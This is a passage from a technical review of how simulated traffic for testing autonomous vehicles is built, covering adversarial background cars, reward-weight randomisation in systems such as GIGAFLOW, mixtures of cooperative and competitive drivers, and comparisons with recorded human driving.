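Guo and colleagues present the angle, which sets how much the attacker tries to disrupt the ego vehicle, as a smooth control over difficulty. In their results, its effect depended on the road. The highway results roughly fit their description. At the intersection, the ego vehicle went from usually succeeding at 45° to always failing at 63°, and two learned ego vehicles also failed almost every time from 63° upwards. At the merge, even the strongest setting had little effect.

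Part of the jump probably comes from a second change in the reward. The attacker loses a point for a collision at 9° and 27° but gains a point at the three higher settings. Guo and colleagues write that the car's goal is not to cause collisions, but above 27° their reward encourages them. At the intersection, the rule-based vehicle's collision rate rose from 0% at 27° to 28% at 45° and 96% at 63°.

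The attacker's own trip also has little effect on its reward. The penalty for standing almost still is 0.5 points of efficiency per step, but at 81° the cosine shrinks this to 0.08. In one example at that setting, the attacker practically stopped in the ego vehicle's lane and stayed there until the crash.

### Attacking through a false preference

Guo and colleagues used one attacker. Zhang and colleagues asked whether dense traffic could endanger the ego vehicle and still behave like traffic. Their study gives the clearest comparison between a mild attack and a direct one.

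In stage 1 they trained ordinary cooperative traffic. Each car got an angle between 0° and 90° that set how its own reward was combined with the average of all the other cars' rewards. A car's own reward rose with speed and fell sharply if it collided, left the road, strayed from its route or entered the wrong lane. As in CoPO, all the cars shared one network, but each car received the true angles of the cars around it as well as its own.

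With that information, Zhang and colleagues' traffic had a higher success rate than CoPO's first-stage traffic at all ten angles tested in each of four scenes. They set every car in a test to the same angle. Their success rate also varied less with the angle in most scenes. A likely reason is that a car can safely go first when it knows that its neighbour tends to yield. The advantage was largest at the merge, where the cars started closest together, and it grew as the researchers added cars.

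Stage 2 adds an ego vehicle that doesn't receive any car's preference angle, since a real car would not. The stage-1 driving network is frozen, and a second, small decision-maker is trained for the background cars. It outputs only a false preference angle for the ego vehicle, which each nearby background car treats as correct. The background cars still receive correct angles for one another. The decision-maker is trained to choose false angles that lower the ego vehicle's reward, while the ego vehicle learns to cope. The two are updated in turns.

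Freezing the stage-1 driver limits the harm because the attacker cannot control steering or speed directly. It can only choose among the behaviours that this driver would produce under some belief about the ego vehicle. The driver was penalised for every crash in training and had no incentive to hurt anyone. If it wrongly believes that the ego vehicle will give way, it may take a gap that it should have left. It will not chase the ego vehicle across the road, because no belief about a neighbour's preference led to that in training.

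The researchers' examples fit this account. In ordinary traffic at the merge, the ego vehicle cut into a gap and the car behind yielded. With a false preference, that car did not yield and the two collided. At the bottleneck, a background car slowed and occupied the lane the ego vehicle wanted, so the ego vehicle had to queue behind the others.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built traffic from direct attackers, which learn their own driving with the ego vehicle's reward in their objective. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over 2,000 test episodes for an ego vehicle trained in cooperative stage-1 traffic.

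| Scene | Cooperative traffic | False preferences | Direct attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 87.2 | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| Bottleneck | 91.2 | 85.2 | 2.4 |
| Merge | 84.8 | 80.2 | 8.4 |
| Roundabout | 87.8 | 84.7 | 17.0 |

The researchers repeated the test with ego vehicles trained among IDM cars, among neutral learned cars and among CoPO cars. Across all 16 combinations of ego vehicle and scene, false preferences lowered success by 1 to 6 points, while direct attackers lowered it by 21 to 89 points. The 2,000 episodes are 200 starting situations run ten times each, so a one-point drop could be due to chance. But false preferences lowered success in all 16 cases, which makes a small real effect much more likely than no effect.

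Direct attackers also changed the ranking of the ego vehicles. At the bottleneck, the vehicle trained among IDM cars ranked last in cooperative traffic, with 52%, but first against direct attackers, with 21%. The one trained in cooperative traffic went from first to last. A tester using only direct attackers would therefore have picked the vehicle that does worst when the other cars drive normally.

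### Which training traffic transferred best

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which kind of traffic prepares an ego vehicle for unfamiliar traffic. They trained six ego vehicles, each in a different kind of traffic, and tested all six in the four kinds without attackers: IDM, neutral learned cars, CoPO and their own cooperative cars.

When the vehicles were tested in traffic they had not trained in, the one trained against false preferences had the highest success rate in all four scenes and the highest speed in nearly all of them. The one trained against direct attackers did worst. Among the other four, the vehicle trained with IDM cars generally transferred worst and the one trained with the cooperative stage-1 cars transferred best, so more capable and more varied background traffic helped even without an attack.

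They then pooled the four kinds of test traffic, which gave 8,000 episodes per ego vehicle in each scene, and compared the winner with its two closest rivals using paired t-tests. The difference was significant at p < 0.0001 in 15 of 16 tests. The rivals' averages included their own training traffic, where a vehicle always did best, which biased the comparison against the winner.

The test also favoured the winner. Zhang and colleagues call all four kinds of test traffic unseen for the winner, but the stage-1 cars run the same frozen driving network it trained against, and differ only in using true preferences. The t-tests also overstate the evidence if they treat repeated runs of the same 200 situations as independent. The advantage is large and consistent enough that it probably holds despite both objections, but all of the traffic was simulated, so the result doesn't show that the advantage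 would carry over to human drivers.

### Why direct attackers stop behaving like drivers

Zhang and colleagues drew each direct attacker's angle uniformly between −90° and 90°, rather than setting them all to −90°, to avoid excessive attacks and add variety. About half the cars therefore put a positive weight on the ego vehicle's reward, but the other half were enough to make it fail nearly every time at the bottleneck.

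One reason is the number of attackers. If 20 cars each have an independent 10% chance of causing a crash, the ego vehicle gets through only 12% of the time. Earlier work used one or two attackers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that adding more overwhelms the ego vehicle and stops the attackers from reaching their own destinations.

The attackers' own reward kept the penalties for leaving the road or entering the wrong lane but dropped the one for collisions, because the attack is meant to cause crashes. The speed term in this reward is negative below half the maximum speed, so a slow car in a queue can gain by crashing, which ends its drive. Without the collision penalty, the cars also had little reason to leave room for one another.

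The direct attackers differed from the cooperative cars in their angles, their crash penalty, the information they had about each other, and whether they took anyone except the ego vehicle into account, so the study doesn't show which difference contributed most to the damage. It would have been useful to also test a direct attacker that was penalized for every crash except one with the ego vehicle.

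An ego vehicle learns little from such traffic, because if it fails 98% of the time, its reward is almost the same whatever it does. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that attackers that aim only for a collision tend to become so aggressive that training turns unstable. It adds that they never look for other failures, such as driving off the road, so the ego vehicle stays weak in those situations.

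### How newer methods keep attackers plausible

Most newer methods add a cost for behaving unlike ordinary traffic. The 2026 method just mentioned gives its attacker the objective

−(ego vehicle's total reward) − τ × distance from normal traffic

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Resemblance to normal traffic does the job that the attacker's own reward did in the earlier formula. The best attacker under this objective picks each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to

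(its probability in normal traffic) × e^(−ego vehicle's reward ÷ τ)

If 1% of drivers cut in hard, leaving the ego vehicle with a reward of 0, and the other 99% keep their lane, leaving it with 10, the attacker cuts in about 7% of the time with τ = 5 and about 60% with τ = 2. A manoeuvre that never happens in normal traffic keeps a probability of zero, however much damage it would do. The method generates a set of candidate trajectories, estimates the ego vehicle's reward for each from its recent driving, and trains the attacker to prefer the more harmful of a pair. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) also kept its policies close to recorded driving to keep them realistic.

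Setting τ is a compromise, because staying closer to normal traffic weakens the attack. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) train one model that favours attack strength and another that favours realism. The tester can choose the balance after training by blending the two networks' weights.

Another remedy is to allow fewer attackers. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start from a model that predicts normal traffic and assign each car a background or attacker role, with at most two attackers per scene. To measure an attacker's contribution, they rerun the scene with that car in its background role and compare the ego vehicle's results. They add a second attacker only when a learned predictor estimates that it would contribute. Forcing two attackers into every scene made the attack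 stronger but the traffic less realistic.

Like Zhang and colleagues, they freeze part of the system, here the fully trained attacker, while the ego vehicle's planner trains against it. Updating both together took more than twice the computation, and one of three runs failed. The resulting attack is mild, lowering the average score of seven planners from 70.2 to 67.5. It mainly reduced their progress and safety margins, and hardly changed their compliance with speed limits and lane directions.

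Attackers with no destination of their own are still in use, however. In the simulator *WorldOcc*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a car for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle, and penalise it for going out of range or for spending time held back by a safety brake. The reward has no term for reaching a destination. They learned the simulator's normal traffic by imitation and used reinforcement learning only for attacks, because recordings contain very few of them.

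### Counting only avoidable crashes

Even a plausible attacker can cause a crash that no driver could have avoided, and such a crash doesn't show how well the ego vehicle drives. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, address this problem more directly than the other methods. They replay each crash with the attacker's movement unchanged and a reference driver in place of the ego vehicle. The reference driver comes from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the crash counts against the ego vehicle.

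In their method, one car attacks at a time. At every step a classifier scores the surrounding cars by how likely each is to threaten the ego vehicle, and a new car becomes the attacker once it has had the top score for five steps in a row. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic controls the attacker's movements. The researchers then adjusted this model by reinforcement learning so that the attacker approaches the ego vehicle and hits it.

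| Method | Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with physically implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |

This is strong evidence that an attacker can be dangerous without behaving absurdly. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of reference model, since two others would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the same crashes. Only 2.2% of the crashes were unavoidable for all three models.

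It is less clear why the method works. Xiao and colleagues call its objective responsibility-aware, but the reward they list has terms only for approaching, hitting and time, not for whether the crash was avoidable. The diffusion model seems to matter more. When they replaced its eight-part output distribution with a single bell curve, the share of crashes that were avoidable fell to 45.2% and implausible motion rose to 27.4%.

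As in log replay, the attacker in this replay doesn't react when the reference driver brakes. "Avoidable" therefore means that a careful driver would have escaped that particular movement, though an attacker that adjusted might still have hit the car. The reference driver also never steers, which suits motorway conflicts better than roundabouts, where the avoidable share fell to 57.5%.

### Competition without any hostility

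Dangerous traffic can arise without a negative weight. In *Modelling Competitive Behaviors in Autonomous Driving Under Generative World Model*, Qiao, Quan and colleagues (2024) give every car the same aim of reaching its destination quickly, and look for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of driving in which no driver would gain by abandoning the pattern while the others keep to it. The drivers' choices can depend on one another's, as they do on a real road.

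The researchers first trained a model on recorded traffic to predict how a scene develops and what human drivers would do in it. The cars then learned inside this model, with a penalty for departing from the predicted human behaviour. In four difficult scenes, including a crowded junction and one with cars driving the wrong way, the cars hogged lanes and merged aggressively until they jammed the road. Each car also received less reward than when it was the only one learning.

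Qiao and colleagues call these drivers competitive, but this report classes them as neutral. They push in only to arrive sooner, which makes their aggression easier to defend as realistic than an attacker's. However, Qiao and colleagues mainly measured how close the drivers came to an equilibrium, and illustrated the aggressive driving with examples. They also acknowledge that their drivers have no explicit constraints and that the method leaves out cooperation, such as yielding at a merge.

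## How are cooperative, neutral and competitive drivers mixed in one simulation?

A designer can mix drivers by training a separate policy for each type, training one policy that takes a preference as an input, randomising the weights in each driver's reward, or putting different kinds of controller in the same scene. With any of these methods, the designer still has to choose how many cars of each type to include and how to spread them across scenes.

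### What a mixture means for one car

Suppose that 50% of drivers are cooperative, 35% neutral and 15% competitive, and that the simulator draws each car's type independently. An ego vehicle that meets six cars has a 0.85⁶ ≈ 38% chance of meeting no competitive driver, so it meets at least one about 62% of the time. A random pair of cars includes at least one competitive driver in 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28% of cases, and both drivers are competitive in about 2%.

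These numbers depend heavily on the share of competitive drivers. The table includes the shares of competitive people found in the two psychological tests, 2.7% on the slider test and 13.7% on the three-option test.

| Competitive share | Ego vehicle meets at least one among six cars | Random pairs that include one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 15% | 5% |
| 13.7% | 59% | 26% |
| 15% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 88% | 51% |

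A designer who takes the share of each driver type from psychology could therefore make competitive drivers rare or common, depending on which test they use.

How the simulator assigns types matters as much as the share of each type. If it draws one type for the whole scene, 15% of scenes contain six competitive drivers and the rest contain none. The ego vehicle still meets 0.9 competitive drivers per scene on average, but it never encounters competitive and cooperative drivers together, and the cooperative drivers never learn to deal with competitive ones.

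A driver's type is also only a label for a weight. In the merge example, a driver blocked only when its angle was below about −14°, so if 15% of drivers were set to −10°, none of them would block. A tester who wants 15% of drivers to obstruct merging cars has to measure how often drivers do this, since giving 15% of them negative angles does not guarantee it.

### Four ways to build the mixture

| Method | Cost | Diversity | Control |
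|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each type | One network per type, each learning only from its own cars | As many kinds of driver as there are networks | Exact shares, but nothing between the types |
| One policy with a preference input | One training run | A continuous range, if the network responds to the input | Any preference in the trained range, without retraining |
| Randomised reward weights | One training run with more inputs | Many driving styles | Separate settings, some of which have little effect |
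| Different controllers in one scene | Little or no extra training | Differences in ability more than in attitude | Exact shares, few settings |

Training a separate policy for each type is the most direct method, but each policy then learns only from its own cars. If the three types train together in the proportions above, the competitive policy learns from 15% of the cars, so it needs almost seven times as much simulated traffic to gather the same amount of experience as it would if every car used it. The designer could instead train each type among its own kind and mix them afterwards, but then the types meet for the first time during the test. Cars can perform poorly among unfamiliar drivers, as with the altruistic cars that trained among conservative drivers and performed worst among aggressive ones.

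With a conditioned policy like CoPO's, every car trains the same network, and the tester can choose any shares of cooperative, neutral and competitive drivers after training. But changing the shares doesn't change what the drivers learned about one another. A driver that trained where few others were competitive will still push into gaps when the tester raises the competitive share to 40%.

### Randomised rewards in GIGAFLOW

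GIGAFLOW is the best-known system that varies drivers through their reward weights. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of people. Training took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, or under $5 per million kilometres. The policy controls up to 150 road users per map, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. This takes little computation because the agents share one network, so a single batched calculation produces every agent's next action.

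Each agent gets a random destination and up to three waypoints on the way. Its reward adds points for reaching them, moving forward, driving along the lane and staying near its centre. It subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration, reversing and elapsed time. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new reward coefficients for each agent. The policy receives 12 such values as inputs, including how close the agent must get to a waypoint, which varies from 2 to 12 metres.

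The collision weight shows how the choice of formula and range determines who is on the road. Sisask and colleagues, whose self-play traffic in Tartu follows GIGAFLOW's design, also randomise this weight, but they use a different formula:

GIGAFLOW: penalty = α + 0.1 × speed, with α between 0 and 3

Tartu: penalty = C × (1 + 0.1 × speed), with C between 0 and 1

Speed is in metres per second. At 36 km/h, the two formulas give these ranges:

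| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 1 to 4 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Reward for one waypoint | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| Waypoints that one collision cancels out | 1 to 4 | 0 to 8 |

GIGAFLOW's most reckless driver still loses a full waypoint's reward in a collision at that speed, because its weight doesn't scale the speed part of the penalty. The Tartu range starts at zero, so it includes both more reckless and more careful drivers than GIGAFLOW's, even though the Tartu weight runs from 0 to 1 and GIGAFLOW's from 0 to 3.

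The GIGAFLOW simulator also varies its road users' length, from 0.8 to 7 metres, and top speed, from about 48 to 108 km/h. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at arbitrary moments. The network doesn't learn from these faulty drivers' own experience, but the other agents have to cope with them. If 5% of agents are temporarily blind, an agent that meets six others has about a 26% chance of meeting at least one blind agent.

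Each agent observes the size, position, heading and speed of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their acceleration, destinations or reward weights. It has access only to its own reward weights, so its policy has to work whether the drivers around it are cooperative, neutral or competitive.

These weights mostly set driving style. As in the Tartu traffic, no reward term includes other drivers' rewards, so even the drivers whom Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call aggressive are neutral. Some neutral GIGAFLOW drivers probably look considerate, because the small penalty for elapsed time stops while an agent stands still. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced this pause to make agents more willing to wait at lights and junctions.

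A designer could add a preference angle as a thirteenth input, but the randomised reward weights would complicate this. At 36 km/h, a careful neighbour (α = 3) loses 4 points in a crash and a reckless one (α = 0) loses 1. A cooperative driver trained on its neighbours' actual rewards would give four times as much weight to preventing the careful neighbour's crash, although both crashes are equally serious. The designer could avoid this by scoring all neighbours with one standard set of weights, in the social term only.

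Anyone who wants to try this can start from the simulation environments, training code and trained agents that Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released in 2026 in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. The agents match GIGAFLOW's benchmark scores. Their version runs the original training recipe on one graphics processor instead of eight. On eight, it handles 10.5 million agent steps per second.

### Do varied weights produce varied driving?

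Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested whether 12 randomly drawn weights produce 12 kinds of variety. They drew 200 random sets of weights and ran the policy on the same nuPlan scenes with each set. They clustered the resulting trajectories and looked for the weight that best predicted the cluster. Then they fixed that weight and repeated the analysis to find the next, six times in all.

The lane-centre bias, which sets how far to one side of the lane a driver prefers to be, had the strongest influence. It was followed by the waypoint radius and the weights on staying centred, comfort, alignment with the lane and staying centred at speed. For example, a driver with a low comfort penalty takes sharper turns, and one with a low alignment weight may make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

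The collision weight was not among the six. This is only weak evidence that it has little effect, because a preference for one side of the lane changes every trajectory, while a greater tolerance of risk shows up only when two vehicles are about to collide. Still, it suggests that most of the visible variety in GIGAFLOW's traffic is in where agents drive and how smoothly, and that a tester who wants variety in how agents treat one another would have to check for it separately.

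Sisask and colleagues checked the effects of individual weights during the last tenth of a training run. Lateral position followed the lane-centre bias closely. Drivers with very low off-road penalty weights left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 all drivers avoided the edge equally well. Sisask and colleagues suggest that hitting the road border brings so little benefit that even a modest penalty deters it.

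Since the simulator draws this weight uniformly between 0 and 1, three-quarters of the drivers are interchangeable in this respect. Drivers with preference angles between about −14° and 18° were also interchangeable in the merge example. Sisask and colleagues used a better sampling method for some other weights. For example, they drew the weight on lane alignment half the time from the lowest tenth of its range and half the time from the rest, so that low values would appear often.

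The collision weight had a much stronger effect, which depended on both drivers. If the 49% of collisions that involved a driver with a weight below 0.1 include the 8% that involved two such drivers, the risk for each kind of pair is as follows.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Risk relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither driver below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One driver below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
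| Both drivers below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 13 |

Since 3.6 × 3.6 is about 13, each reckless driver multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor, whoever the other driver is. Sisask and colleagues similarly suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, so a careful driver can't always prevent one alone. By this arithmetic, doubling the share of reckless drivers from 10% to 20% would raise the number of collisions by about 45% if nobody changed how they drove. In practice, the other drivers would probably become more cautious if they trained in the new mixture.

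### Choosing who meets whom

The systems above leave encounters to chance. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, chose them by hand. They studied two cars that meet on a narrow road with obstacles, where one usually has to pull aside for the other. Their Personality Modeling Network trains each car on

α × own reward + β × sum of the rewards of other cars within 40 metres

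with α + β = 1 and neither weight below zero. At α = 1 the driver is neutral, and at α = 0.5 it counts the other car as much as itself. With one other car, α = 0.4 corresponds to a preference angle of 56°. There are no competitive drivers in this system.

The researchers kept the goal reward and the collision penalty out of this split, so even a driver with α = 0 tries to reach its goal and avoid crashing. As in CoPO, the value function has one part for the driver's own reward and another for the cooperative reward.

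Collisions became more common as α rose in every road layout, but the pair of personalities with the highest success rate varied by layout. Personality didn't always determine who gave way. In one scene, a car with α = 0.6 yielded to a car with α = 0.4 because the road made it easier for the first car to slow down. Setting the share of each personality in a simulation therefore doesn't determine how often drivers yield.

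Liu, Hu and colleagues then trained background traffic with six pairs of personalities and trained an ego vehicle in that traffic, without giving it the personality it was facing as input. They compared it with vehicles trained by three standard methods: IPPO, which trains independent learners; MAPPO, which adds a critic that observes the whole scene; and MFPO, which approximates the other cars by their average effect. The table gives the average success rate (%) against six personalities from α = 0 to α = 1, with the lowest of the six rates in brackets.

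| Training method | Easiest road | Middle road | Hardest road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied personalities | 86 (68) | 62 (26) | 53 (35) |
| MAPPO | 71 (33) | 52 (15) | 13 (3) |
| MFPO | 33 (0) | 12 (0) | 48 (17) |
| IPPO | 45 (2) | 27 (1) | 13 (1) |

The vehicle trained with varied personalities had the best average performance on all three roads, and also the best worst-case performance. The standard methods often did well against one personality but failed against another. On the easiest road, for example, IPPO's success rate was 98% against a neutral driver and 2% against a driver with α = 0.8.

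The comparison is biased towards the vehicle with varied training, because its test partners came from the same family of drivers as its training partners. However, it also succeeded in 42 to 97% of runs against cars controlled by the three standard methods, which were not in its training. The benefit of varied partners is therefore probably real, but its size is hard to judge.

The vehicle's worst result, 26% on the middle road, was against the fully cooperative driver. That driver gets no reward for its own speed or progress, so it may have had too little reason to go first when somebody had to. Very altruistic drivers similarly wait for each other at a gap between parked cars.

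### Rewarding drivers for being different

*MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety directly, whereas random weights produce variety only if training happens to respond to them. It trains an end-to-end planner, a network that goes from camera images to a driving trajectory. Training needs no external simulator because the model predicts how a scene will develop in its own internal representation. One planner drives the ego vehicle, and several others can drive the surrounding cars that are likely to interact with it. At the start of each run, the system picks a planner for each of these cars according to its behaviour category. A simpler prediction module moves the remaining cars.

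The system compares the planners by summarising each trajectory with measures that include mean acceleration, jerk, the shortest time to collision, distance from the lane centre and the timing of lane changes. A diversity reward then penalises planners whose behaviour overlaps. Without it, reinforcement learning could push all the planners to drive the same way.

The full method raised the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, by more than 25%. Yasarla and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of interactive training and the diversity reward.

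The quantities in the description measure driving style, with the possible exception of time to collision. A planner can earn the diversity reward by braking later or keeping further to the left, regardless of how that affects other drivers. The total reward also increases with the progress and safety of every controlled vehicle, so it gives no planner an incentive to hold up the others. A designer could get cooperative and competitive drivers from this approach by adding to the description how much each driver delays its neighbours.

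### Replay, IDM and learned cars in one scene

Mixing controllers takes little computing power, because the simulator can concentrate it on the few cars that matter. nuPlan-R used learned agents for the cars most involved with the ego vehicle and replayed the rest. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) also starts from recorded drives and turns them into interactive scenes, using what it calls a mixed-agent framework. Its trained driver averaged 93.57 out of 100 across three nuPlan test sets, counting both replayed and reactive traffic. That is higher than the recorded human drive scored on each set, though the result doesn't isolate the mixture's contribution.

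When a simulation mixes cars run by different controllers, the cars differ mainly in what they are able to do. Neither an IDM car nor a replayed car makes room for a merging car, so from the ramp both look like competitive drivers. But unlike competitive drivers, they don't respond to incentives, so an ego vehicle that learns from them may learn the wrong lesson about cars that block it.

GIGAFLOW's failures show how much a policy's score can depend on how other road users are controlled. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the other cars follow their recorded paths while IDM sets their speed. The GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each one and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision. They judged only five collisions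 to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, replayed pedestrians walking into the vehicle caused 4 of its 15 collisions. The developers were judging their own policy, but the causes they name are well-known limits of replay and IDM.

### Hidden and visible types

A driver responds differently to a mix of drivers when it knows each driver's type. Suppose an ego vehicle on a ramp earns 3 points for moving in front of a cooperative driver, 1 point for moving in front of a neutral one, and nothing for waiting. If it tries to move in front of a competitive driver who closes the gap, it loses 10 points on average.

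If the types are visible, the ego vehicle goes in front of cooperative and neutral drivers and waits for competitive ones. With the 50–35–15 mixture, it earns 1.85 points per encounter on average. If the types are hidden, it has to treat every driver the same way. Going earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.35 points on average, so it always goes, and loses 10 points in the 15% of encounters where the other driver is competitive.

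Suppose the competitive share rises to 20% and the cooperative share falls to 45%. Going then earns −0.3 points, so an ego vehicle that can't see the drivers' types always waits, even for cooperative drivers. It switches from going to waiting at a competitive share of about 18%. An ego vehicle that can see the types treats each driver as before.

Small changes in the shares can therefore change how a whole population behaves when types are hidden, as they are in GIGAFLOW. Unlike Zhang, Xue and colleagues' cooperative cars, real drivers can't read their neighbours' angles, but they can watch a driver for a few seconds and form an impression. GIGAFLOW's policy can't do this because it has no memory and sees only current positions and speeds. Its best response is to drive in a way that works reasonably well against the whole mixture.

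### Where do the shares come from?

Designers mostly determine the mix of drivers, often unintentionally, when they choose how to draw each driver's parameters. A tenth of Sisask and colleagues' drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 because the weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. GIGAFLOW's range of 0 to 3 puts 3% of its drivers below the same value. If a designer drew preference angles uniformly between −45° and 45°, 34% of drivers would block in the merge example, 36% would hold their speed and 30% would yield. That is far more blocking than any of the psychological tests would suggest, even though a uniform draw looks even-handed.

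Liu, Hu and colleagues and Distelzweig and colleagues set their mixtures by hand, and CoPO's distribution of angles didn't come from data about people either.

Recorded driving could provide better shares of each driver type. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the policy drives as much like a recorded driver as possible. They propose this as a way to find one good driving style, but repeating it for thousands of recorded drivers would give a distribution of weights that a simulator could draw from.

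The same idea is harder to apply to preference angles, because different populations can produce the same recordings. Suppose that half of all drivers are patient and yield at a merge when their angle is above 4°, while the other half are impatient and yield only above 34°. If everyone has an angle of 20°, the patient half yields. If half of the drivers have an angle of 0° and half have 45°, regardless of patience, the half at 45° yields. A camera at the ramp would record 50% yielding in both cases. A second situation in which yielding delays a driver very little would distinguish the two populations, since everyone in the first would yield but only half of the second.

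Such an estimate would also need many drivers. Measuring a competitive share of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require correctly classifying about 1,100 drivers. Each would have to be recorded in a real conflict of interest, because a competitive driver on an empty road drives like anyone else.

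## Do these drivers interact the way people do?

Learned drivers now resemble recorded traffic fairly closely on average, but there is much less evidence that they treat one another as people do. The most realistic self-play drivers are neutral, so their scores are a poor guide to how realistic cooperative and competitive drivers are. Studies of human drivers give some support to the idea of a preference angle, but they also suggest that the angle changes within seconds and that caution alone can explain some behaviour that looks like concern for others.

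### How researchers measure realism

Researchers measure realism in single trajectories, in many simulated versions of the same scene, and in encounters between two road users.

To evaluate a single trajectory, researchers start a simulated car where a real one started and measure how far apart the two get. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the simulated and recorded positions over a set period, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end of it. Under both measures, any departure from the recording counts as a mistake. Suppose half of all drivers at an on-ramp would let a merging car in, but the recorded driver did not. A simulated driver that yields is just as humanlike, but if yielding puts it one second behind the recorded car at 36 km/h, its error is 10 metres.

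The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) reduces this problem by simulating each scene 32 times. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a self-play study discussed below, lists the nine quantities behind the WOSAC score. Four concern movement (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), and three concern interaction (distance to the nearest road user, collisions and time to collision). The other two are distance to the road edge and driving off the road.

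For each quantity, the score depends on how likely the recorded value is, given the spread of the 32 simulations. If the recorded driver braked and 16 of the 32 simulated drivers also braked, the recorded behaviour had a probability of about one half. If none of them braked, the probability was close to zero. A weighted average of the nine results gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because nobody can predict a driver's exact speed. On the 2025 version of the test, Chang and colleagues' simulated drivers scored 0.722 overall, with 0.951 for collisions but only 0.162 for speed. That version calculates the score differently from the 2023 and 2024 versions, so scores are comparable only within one version.

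None of the nine quantities measures who went first. If a simulated car merges ahead of a car in the main lane when the real car merged behind it, the speeds and distances may be nearly the same. A simulator could therefore score well on WOSAC even if the wrong drivers give way.

Researchers study interactions directly by finding pairs of road users who got in each other's way and comparing who went first, how large the gap was and how close the pair came to crashing. A common measure is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one car leaving the point where their paths cross and the other car reaching it. A PET of half a second is a near miss, while five seconds leaves plenty of time.

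### Preference angles in recorded merges

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, tested whether a preference angle helps predict how real drivers behave. They used 92 merges into congested traffic from recordings of US Highway 101. In their model, each driver maximises the standard formula, with reward functions learned from the recordings. The model then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver would gain by changing only their own plan.

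The model estimates a driver's angle from how the car moves. It predicts the path the driver would take at each of several angles, compares those paths with the actual one, and gives more weight to the angles whose paths match best. The table shows the squared error in predicted position for four versions of the model, relative to the simplest one.

| Version | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
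| Drivers respond to each other, all neutral | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the fixed angle that fits best | 0.821 |
| The model updates each driver's angle during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement is in squared error, so the typical distance between prediction and reality fell by only about 13%. Most of the improvement came from letting drivers have different angles, and only 5 percentage points came from letting neutral drivers respond to each other.

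This is good evidence that one number per driver can capture differences between drivers, but weaker evidence that the number measures concern for others. The comparison did not include a number for each driver's patience, which might have worked as well because patience also affects when a driver yields.

The same problem affects Schwarting and colleagues' estimate that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). A driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting. If the model's reward functions don't fully include that loss, the estimate will count urgency as competitiveness.

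The angles also changed during a single merge. In one example, the driver in the main lane started out neutral and left too small a gap. About three seconds later, the driver dropped back and the estimated angle rose. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and the angle returned to neutral. Some of this change is probably noise, because in a simulation of a driver with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other.

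### Left turns in Shanghai

Zhao, Sun and Wang (*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, 2023) found similar changes at an intersection in Shanghai. They filmed 100 minutes of evening rush-hour traffic there and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car going straight.

This study also uses an angle, but it has a different meaning than in CoPO, so 20° represents a different preference in each. The cosine multiplies a driver's individual reward for making progress and following the lane. The sine multiplies a group reward for keeping the two cars apart and delaying their closest approach. A driver with a positive angle is therefore rewarded for avoiding a conflict, but not necessarily for shortening the other driver's wait.

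| Outcome | Average angle, turning car | Average angle, oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Turning car yields | 11° | 1° |
| Turning car goes first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° |
| Turning car goes first, competitively | −19° | −2° |

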